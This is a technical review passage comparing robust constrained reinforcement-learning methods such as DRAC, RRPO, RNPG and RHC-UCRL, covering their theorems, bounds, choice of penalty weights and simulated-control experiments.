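Early in training, the safety policy is poor and its safe set is small, so many states that a better policy could protect get the maximum multiplier. As the set grows to include them, their loss switches and λ(s) can fall. The switch happens where the estimated safety value crosses zero, so an error that changes an estimate from +0.01 to −0.01 makes λ(s) rise towards λ_max instead of falling. Because nearby states share the same network, this could make the agent overcautious just inside the boundary. DRAC's published results include no curves of λ(s), so they don't show how often this happens.

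### What DRAC's theorem covers

The convergence theorem is about a simpler procedure called dual policy iteration, which has no multiplier. It alternates between two jobs:

1. Compute the safety value of the current safety policy under the worst pushes, then switch to the safest action at every state. Repeat this n times.
2. Compute the worst-case reward of the task policy, then improve it using only actions that stay inside the current safe set. Outside the set, copy the safety policy.

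Each repetition of the first job leaves every safety value the same or higher, so the safe set never shrinks. The values also have an upper limit, so they converge. Once the safe set stops changing, the second job is an unconstrained two-player game over reward. According to the theorem, both policies converge to the best ones if the procedure runs long enough.

The proof uses tables of exact values over finite sets of states, actions and disturbances. DRAC's developers argue that the growing safe set helps stabilise training with networks. That is plausible, but the proof's guarantee doesn't extend to networks, because a gradient step or an estimation error can lower a safety value and shrink the set.

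With tables, the safety calculation can also be finished before training the task policy. The developers warn against doing this with neural networks. The task policy visits different states from those in the safety critic's training data, so the critic may be wrong in the states where the task policy needs it. Training the critic and the task policy together addresses this, but the task policy then learns from a critic that keeps changing.

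### Tests under attack

The experiments use three simulated tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart to a target and must keep the pole's angle within 0.2 of upright. The agent's force ranges from −1 to 1, and the adversary's from −0.5 to 0.5. In RacingCar, a four-wheeled car must follow a track without crossing its boundaries, and each of the adversary's two inputs is at most a quarter as strong as the agent's. In Walker2D, a two-legged figure walks while keeping its torso height between 1.0 and 1.8 and its tilt within 0.25, and the adversary pushes on its torso and feet.

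Every method had five training runs per task. The tests had no attack, an attack by DRAC's safety adversary or an attack by its performance adversary. The table summarises which methods stayed safe:

| Method | Adversaries during training | Safe with no attack | Safe under both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a bonus for safety | None | No | No |
| Robust SAC with a bonus for safety | Performance | No | No |
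| SAC with a multiplier | None | Yes | No |
| Reachable actor-critic | None | Yes | No |
| DRAC without its performance adversary | Safety | Yes | Yes |
| DRAC | Both | Yes | Yes |

The published results are learning curves, without a table of final scores. Reachable actor-critic also tries to stay in a safe set, but it computes that set without disturbances. Its failures under attack therefore support including disturbances when computing the safe set.

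Removing the performance adversary did not reduce safety, even under performance attacks that this version had not been trained against. This is expected in theory because a robust invariant set accounts for every disturbance within the limits, whatever its purpose. The full method earned considerably more reward than this version. It also earned more than reachable actor-critic and SAC with a multiplier when there was no attack, which is surprising because robustness usually lowers reward somewhat in normal conditions. The disturbances may have helped by showing the agent a wider range of states during training.

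The attacks came from DRAC's own adversaries, which is a weak test for every method in the table. These adversaries had not trained against the other agents, so a tailored attack could hurt those agents more. DRAC had spent its whole training learning to withstand them. A stricter test would be to freeze each finished policy and train a new adversary against it.

### What separation gains and costs

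The main advantage of separate adversaries is that neither one's target depends on λ. R3C's cost estimate therefore matches the strict constraint at every λ, which prevents the drift to λ = 0 seen in the hand-solved game. DRAC's safety critic evaluates the safety policy, so it doesn't change directly with λ or even with the task policy.

The drawback of R3C is that no single simulator can produce its training target. At the same step, the reward critic may assume a heavy pole and the cost critic a light one. Even with exact estimates, R3C can therefore have the conflicting gradients of the junction example and the duality gap that Ma, Chen and colleagues found.

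The mismatch matters less in DRAC because an action must be safe under every disturbance, regardless of its reward, so the worst cases for reward and safety need not come from the same run. Where the agent is well inside the safe set, λ(s) can fall to zero, which leaves only the reward adversary's disturbance in the target. The two disturbances matter together mainly near the edge of the safe set.

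This requires DRAC to train eight networks at once, while R3C trains a policy, its critics and one scalar multiplier. An error in DRAC's safety critic affects the safety policy, the safety adversary, the task policy and the multiplier. For a cumulative budget and a few plausible simulators, R3C is easier to check because an engineer can run the finished policy in each simulator and measure reward and cost directly.

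### Separate worst cases without a multiplier

Sun and colleagues keep the separate worst cases and drop the multiplier. Their method, robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), treats a cumulative constraint in four steps, here translated into costs:

1. For the current policy, take gradient steps on the dynamics towards lower reward, returning to the nearest point in the uncertainty set whenever a step leaves it.
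2. Improve the policy's reward under those dynamics, with a limit δ on the average KL distance it can move.
3. Find the dynamics that maximise the old policy's cost in the same way.
4. Move to the nearest policy whose predicted cost under those dynamics is within budget.

The worst dynamics for the old policy may not be the worst for the new one. Sun and colleagues bound the resulting error, which limits how far worst-case reward can fall and how far worst-case cost can exceed the budget in each update. They call the first limit a guarantee of reward improvement, but the bound is negative, so it allows reward to fall. It is also very loose. With two actions and γ = 0.99, δ would have to be below about 2.5 billionths for the theorem to rule out losing the maximum possible return in one update.

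The experiments are more encouraging. Sun and colleagues tested RCPO on three small problems, with five runs on each. RCPO satisfied the constraint throughout training in a gambling problem and was the only method to satisfy it in a grid with slippery ice. A constrained method without an adversary and a robust method without a constraint violated it in both problems. In a larger task with neural networks and added noise, RCPO earned much more reward than two non-robust methods, and its final policy satisfied the constraint.

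Dropping the multiplier removes the oscillation between it and the policy, but the updates for the two worst cases can still counteract each other. If the budget in the earlier example is 0.5 and the agent starts by going straight at both junctions, step 2 makes it turn more often at A. Step 4 then cancels most of that change and adds some turning at B, which lowers the reward. The next update reverses this, and the policy stays close to where it started.

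## Replacing the learned multiplier with a one-sided penalty

The method of Sun and colleagues projects the policy back towards the budget and needs no multiplier. Three newer methods also avoid learning one, which removes the delayed feedback that makes the agent and the multiplier cycle. Rectified robust policy optimisation (RRPO) switches between raising reward and lowering cost. Robust natural policy gradient (RNPG) improves whichever of two scores is worse. RHC-UCRL applies a penalty with a fixed weight to cost above the budget and gives no bonus for staying below it.

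### RRPO works on one return at a time

Ma and colleagues adapted RRPO from CRPO, a 2021 algorithm by Xu, Liang and Lan for constrained problems with fixed dynamics. CRPO takes a step to raise reward when the policy is within budget and a step to lower cost when it isn't. RRPO uses the lowest reward and the highest cost over the uncertainty set, and it keeps a reward target z. With a tolerance δ, each round does one of three things:

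1. If C is above d + δ, the agent takes a step that lowers C.
2. If C is acceptable but V is below z − δ, the agent takes a step that raises V.
3. If both are acceptable, the algorithm saves the policy and sets z to its V.

The steps have the same multiplicative form as mirror descent, and no weight ever combines reward with cost.

The third case in the pseudo-code changes the target but not the policy, so with exact evaluations the next round repeats the same step. For example, if z starts at 0 and a car has a safe, slow policy worth 2, the algorithm would save that policy, set z to 2 and never learn to drive faster. The experiments do show learning, so the code presumably takes a reward step here too, as CRPO does.

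According to the theorem, after T rounds the saved policy's reward shortfall and overspend are both at most of order 1/√T, plus a term proportional to c. Here c is the largest total variation distance (half the L1 distance) between any two members of the uncertainty set. Reaching an error of ε on top of that term takes about 1/ε² rounds and 1/ε⁴ samples.

The first version of the paper left out c. Ma and colleagues credit Ghosh, a co-author of RNPG, and Kitamura, who both commented on it during open review, with helping to correct the error. One part of the required tolerance is 2ℓc/(1 − γ)², where ℓ measures how strongly visit frequencies respond to the dynamics. At γ = 0.99 and ℓ = 1, that part is 20,000c, while the largest possible return is 100. The guarantee is therefore vacuous once two members of the set differ by half a percentage point of probability, however long training runs.

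The experiments use larger changes than that. In a 4-by-6 grid with a short risky route and a longer safe one, RRPO learned the safe route and CRPO the short one. In Mountain Car, where the agent incurs a cost for every step at a speed above 0.06, RRPO had a much lower cost than CRPO when gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.003. CRPO trained without an adversary, so these comparisons show the value of worst-case evaluation.

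A third task, HalfCheetah, tests the effect of removing the multiplier more directly. A simulated robot has to run fast on limited energy, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* compares RRPO with a robust method that learns a multiplier. RRPO earned more reward than that method within the energy limit. Its final reward also varied much less than that of a robust version of CRPO, which picks its final policy at random from those it visited. Most of that difference arises because RRPO saves its best safe policy, which a method with a multiplier could also do.

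### RNPG works on the worse of two scores

Ganguly and colleagues presented RNPG at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. With H = 1/(1 − γ) again the largest possible return, the problem becomes

min over π of max( (H − V)/λ, C − d )

V and C are again each evaluated under their own worst-case dynamics. In each round, the algorithm takes a KL-penalised step on whichever term is larger, under that term's dynamics. At the end, it returns the visited policy with the lowest score.

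For a policy within budget, the reward term is at least as large as the cost term. The agent therefore keeps pursuing reward until its overspend equals (H − V)/λ, so the ideal solution can exceed the budget slightly. Setting λ = 2H/ε limits this overspend to ε; at γ = 0.99, for example, a limit of 1 requires λ = 200. To remove the overspend, Ganguly and colleagues add a margin ξ to the cost term so that the agent aims for a smaller budget.

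With the margin, RNPG is guaranteed to find a policy that stays within budget and comes within ε of the best reward after about 1/(ε²ξ²) rounds. Without the margin, the policy may exceed the budget by up to ε, and the number of rounds rises to about 1/ε⁴.

The first guarantee assumes that the best safe policy leaves at least ξ of its budget unused, which excludes most problems where the budget matters. With budget left over, any small enough change to that policy is also safe, so none of those changes can raise its reward. Under an sa-rectangular uncertainty set with every state a possible start, a policy that no small change improves is the best overall, so the best safe policy is also the best policy without the constraint. The proof also supports a more useful guarantee, that RNPG stays within the real budget and comes within ε of the best policy that leaves ξ unused.

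### Whether the guarantees depend on the withdrawn result

Neither proof relies on the epigraph theorem that Kitamura et al. withdrew. RNPG uses that paper only for a procedure that computes worst cases in a KL set and for the convergence rate it claims to improve on. But RNPG also minimises the larger of a reward shortfall and a constraint violation, so it faces the same conflict between gradients, which its proof handles with two strong assumptions.

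One assumption is that a single policy minimises the score from every starting state. The next step in the proof is that, when cost is the larger term, the current policy's cost is at least as high as the best policy's from every state. This doesn't follow. In the junction example with a budget of 0.5, an agent that turns 10% of the time at A and never at B has a worst-case cost of 0.55, which is over budget. But its cost from A alone is at most 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the best safe policy.

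A hand calculation shows how this can mislead training. Suppose the agent alternates small KL steps on reward and cost, as both RRPO and RNPG do near the budget. If it starts by turning 5% of the time at each junction, it drifts back to going straight at both, with a reward of 6, whereas starting at 50% leads it to the best safe policy, with a reward of 6.175. RNPG's pseudo-code starts from a uniform policy, which happens to avoid this problem.

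The other assumption limits the adversary. For every transition, γ times its probability under any member of the set must be at most β times its nominal probability, with β below 1. At γ = 0.99, a transition with a nominal probability of 10% can rise to at most about 10.1%. The junction example exceeds this limit, so it doesn't refute the theorem. But with an adversary this weak, the problem is close to an ordinary CMDP, where reward and cost share the same dynamics and the conflict largely disappears. Ganguly and colleagues did not enforce the limit in their experiments and report that RNPG still worked well.

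### RNPG's speed and its choice of λ

The main comparison is with EpiRC-PGS, the epigraph method. These are the running times at γ = 0.99:

| Task | RNPG | EpiRC-PGS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| River-swim, 6 states | 49 s | 229 s | 4.7 |
| Random problem, 15 states and 20 actions | 78 s | 316 s | 4.0 |
| Frozen lake, 4-by-4 grid | 160 s | 561 s | 3.5 |
| Garbage collection, 4-by-4 grid | 177 s | 400 s | 2.3 |

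Ganguly and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to removing the binary search. But both methods ran 1,000 updates, so the times must also reflect how long each update takes. EpiRC-PGS split its updates into ten searches of 100 steps each, and 100 steps may have been too few to tell whether a reward target was reachable.

In river-swim, a swimmer earns the most at the far bank, where the danger is also greatest. RNPG was the only method to stay within the budget of 42, while EpiRC-PGS earned more reward but went well over budget. In garbage collection, EpiRC-PGS again broke the constraint and RNPG satisfied it. All the methods were safe in the other two tasks, and RNPG earned the most reward.

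Ganguly and colleagues used λ = 50 in every RNPG run, which they take as evidence that λ needs no tuning. But they also say they chose 50 because it gave a safe policy in every task, and their river-swim tests show that a higher λ lowers both reward and cost. Their formula permits an overspend of 4 at λ = 50. They conclude that penalising KL works better than penalising squared distance, because the squared-distance variant went slightly over budget in river-swim. But that variant ran with λ = 10, and a lower λ would also produce an overspend.

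### An adversary facing a one-sided penalty

Both of these methods compute the worst reward and the worst cost separately. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, return to a single adversary. Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, is for a machine whose next state depends on the agent's action, an opponent's action and some random noise. The opponent could be wind, or a driver who refuses to let the agent's car merge. In terms of costs, the agent solves

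max over π, min over adversary policies of V − λ · max(0, C − d)

with λ fixed at a high value. This is the same score as Bossens and Nitanda's robust Lagrangian, with λ in place of their cap B.

In the two-dynamics example from the start, the sluggish engine (A) gives V = 6 and C = 2, and the worn brakes (B) give V = 9 and C = 5. With a budget of 3, the one-sided score is 6 under A and 9 − 2λ under B, so the adversary picks B whenever λ exceeds 1.5. With a budget of 6, neither violates the constraint, so the adversary picks A because its reward is lower. A high λ therefore makes the adversary raise the cost when it can cause a violation and lower the reward when it can't. Because λ is fixed, it can't drift to zero as the learned multiplier did.

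This depends on the adversary comparing A with B directly. An adversary that learns in small steps may never find B. Give it a mixture with weight q on B, so that the score is

6 + 3q − λ · max(0, 3q − 1)

When q is below 1/3, the cost is within budget and the penalty is zero, so the adversary's gradient comes only from reward and pushes it towards A. At λ = 30, an adversary that starts at q = 0.3 ends at A with a score of 6, although B would give −51. With the same fixed λ, the ordinary Lagrangian pushes the adversary towards B from any starting point, because it counts every change in cost. The one-sided penalty avoids rewarding excess caution by ignoring unused budget, but this also means that, within budget, it doesn't show a gradient-based adversary which direction leads to violations.

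### How far the objection to a single adversary carries over

Ganguly and colleagues reject the usual multiplier approach because the worst adversary for reward may differ from the worst for cost, so a single adversary attacking a combined score cannot represent both. Their replacement also has one adversary attacking a combined score. It separates the two problems, as they say it does, only in the limit of very large λ, where the game becomes the strict RCMDP.

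The objection still applies at a finite λ. In the earlier choice between driving fast and slowly with a budget of 2.5, driving fast gives the returns of A or B above, and driving slowly gives V = 2 and C = 2 under both. The best safe policy drives fast on one trip in six. If the agent drives fast slightly more often, worn brakes put it over budget, but they also give it more reward than the sluggish engine would. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the sluggish engine until the penalty outweighs that extra reward, and the agent receives no penalty for the violation.

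For any λ above 7/3, the agent's best response has a worst-case overspend of 0.5/(λ − 1). This overspend is 0.056 at λ = 10 and 0.017 at λ = 30, and it never reaches zero. With separate worst cases, any λ above 4/3 would give the best safe policy exactly. The paper's analysis also allows an overspend proportional to the largest possible reward divided by λ.

### Optimistic and pessimistic models

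RHC-UCRL doesn't know the dynamics in advance. It learns them from episodes in which the agent and the adversary both act, and extends RH-UCRL, a 2021 method by Curi, Bogunovic and Krause that has no constraint. For every state and pair of actions, the learned model predicts a next state and a margin of error. The algorithm treats any dynamics inside these margins as plausible:

next state = prediction + β · η · (uncertainty)

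β sets the width of the margin, and η can take any value between −1 and 1 in each dimension. The optimistic model chooses η to give the agent the highest return, and the pessimistic model chooses it to give the lowest. If the model predicts a gap of 10 metres to the car ahead, give or take 2, the optimistic gap is 12 and the pessimistic gap is 8. Ganguly and colleagues call these imagined outcomes hallucinations. As data accumulate the margin shrinks, and the two models converge.

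In each episode, the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case score under the optimistic model, so it tries behaviour that might be good. The adversary then chooses the most damaging response to that policy under the pessimistic model, so it tries attacks that might be harmful. Both act in the real environment, and the algorithm updates the model with the results. The optimism makes the method unsuitable for learning on a real road, because the agent treats an uncertain manoeuvre as safe until the data show otherwise.

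The theory assumes that both players solve their problems exactly, which Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge is hard. In practice, they use neural networks for the agent, the adversary and η, and train them by gradient steps. The agent also needs its own practice adversary under the optimistic model. The method therefore avoids learning a multiplier but still trains many networks at once.

### Regret and violation bounds

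The theorem bounds two totals over T episodes, regret and violation. Regret is the total shortfall of each policy's worst-case reward relative to the best safe policy's. Violation is the total amount by which episodes exceed the budget, so a safe episode can't cancel an unsafe one. An agent that swings between exceeding the budget and staying under it would look safe on average, but its violation would still grow with every unsafe episode.

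The regret bound is of order

(L_r + λL_u) · βᴴ · Kᴴ · H^1.5 · √(TΓ)

In this bound H is the number of steps in an episode, and Γ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. L_r and L_u measure how sharply reward and cost respond to a change in the state or actions. K depends on how sharply the dynamics, the uncertainty estimates and the two policies respond:

K = (1 + L_f + 2L_σ) · √(1 + L_π² + L_adv²)

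K is raised to the power H because a small error in the first predicted state can grow at every later step. If all four constants are 1, K is about 6.9, and for a 10-step episode Kᴴ is about 250 million. CartPole episodes last up to 500 steps, and at that length Kᴴ would exceed 10¹⁵⁰ even with K = 2. RH-UCRL's bound has the same exponential dependence on H, so the constraint did not introduce it. For a fixed episode length, the average regret still tends to zero if β and Γ grow slowly enough, but the bound gives no useful estimate of how many episodes a task of realistic length needs.

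The theorem sets λ = T^κ, with κ between 0 and 1/2, before training starts. The regret bound grows in proportion to λ, but a lower λ allows more violation because each episode can exceed the constraint limit by an amount proportional to 1/λ. The published violation bound absorbs this 1/λ term into a factor 1 + α, where α grows as the model becomes more certain. Ignoring β and Γ, the regret bound grows as T^(1/2 + κ) and the violation bound as T^(1 − κ). At κ = 1/4 both grow as T^(3/4), so reducing the bound on average violation tenfold takes 10,000 times as many episodes.

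The theorem also counts violation only against the adversary that played in each episode, and another adversary might cause more. If the one that played minimised the score, no other could exceed its violation by more than the range of possible reward divided by λ. For CartPole, with returns of up to 500 and λ = 30, this bound allows an uncounted violation of almost 17, more than half the task's cost limit of 30.

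### CartPole and Pendulum

Ganguly and colleagues tested RHC-UCRL on two standard control tasks against one baseline, RH-UCRL.

In CartPole, the adversary disturbs the speeds of the cart and the pole. The cost at each step is the cart's distance from the centre, so a total of 30 over 500 steps means an average distance of 0.06. With λ = 30, RHC-UCRL stayed below the limit and reached a reward close to 500 after about 4,000 episodes. RH-UCRL, which is unconstrained, broke the limit from about episode 1,000 onwards and, surprisingly, earned slightly less reward. Keeping the cart near the centre probably helps with reward too, because an episode ends if the cart leaves the track.

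In Pendulum, the adversary disturbs the pendulum's angle and angular speed, and each step when its height is below 0.7 counts 1 toward the constraint limit. With λ = 50, RHC-UCRL stayed within the limit and its performance settled after about 1,000 episodes. RH-UCRL earned more reward but was unsafe throughout the evaluation.

These results show that penalizing violations reduces them. No other method in the comparison had a constraint, so the results provide little evidence about whether a fixed one-sided penalty is better than a learned multiplier, or whether the adversary made the agent safer. Ganguly and colleagues left out RNPG, RRPO and EpiRC-PGS, explaining that those methods address a different kind of robustness, based on uncertainty sets around a nominal model.

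That distinction also underlies their claim to have produced, to their knowledge, the first study of safety-constrained learning under explicit adversarial dynamics. They describe uncertainty sets as passive and their own adversary as responding to the agent's policy. But the worst case in an uncertainty set also depends on the policy. An opponent that picks one action in each state, whatever the agent does there, is choosing from an s-rectangular set (apart from the theorem's requirement that its policy be smooth). The paper also doesn't cite Bossens, who trained a neural-network adversary against a constrained agent in 2023, or DRAC, whose adversaries push on the machine at every step. The combination of an explicit adversary, unknown dynamics and bounds on both regret and violation may still be new.

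### The price of a fixed λ

In the pace game with a fixed λ and a one-sided penalty, an agent driving at pace x scores x − λ · max(0, x − 1). The slope of the score is 1 below the budget of 1 and 1 − λ above it. The agent therefore speeds up without limit if λ is less than 1, but returns to the budget if λ is greater than 1, without the outward spiral that the learned multiplier produces.

However, the slope changes abruptly at the budget. At λ = 30 and a step size of 0.01, an agent that goes just over the budget slows by 0.29 in one step and then needs about 29 steps to climb back. This cycle repeats, so its pace averages about 0.86 and 14% of the budget goes unused. At λ = 2, the drop is only 0.01. If worn brakes double the cost, the safe pace falls to 0.5 and the drop at λ = 30 exceeds it, so the car stops completely before speeding up again. Smaller steps reduce the swings but slow learning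 below the budget, where the slope is still 1. Limiting how far the policy can move in one update would also reduce the drop.

Noise in the cost estimate makes the agent more cautious. If the estimate fluctuates around the budget, overestimates trigger a large penalty while underestimates bring no reward, so the agent learns to leave a margin below the budget. A learned multiplier would correct for this by falling as unused budget accumulated, but a fixed λ cannot adjust.

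The right λ depends on the units of cost, as does the weight in a penalised return. RHC-UCRL's λ is a hyperparameter with a different value in each of the two tasks, and choosing it requires some idea of how much reward the agent could gain by violating the constraint. Learning the multiplier was meant to supply that information. RRPO doesn't require choosing λ because it never weighs reward against cost, but it has to compute the worst case for both in every round and needs a chosen tolerance δ.
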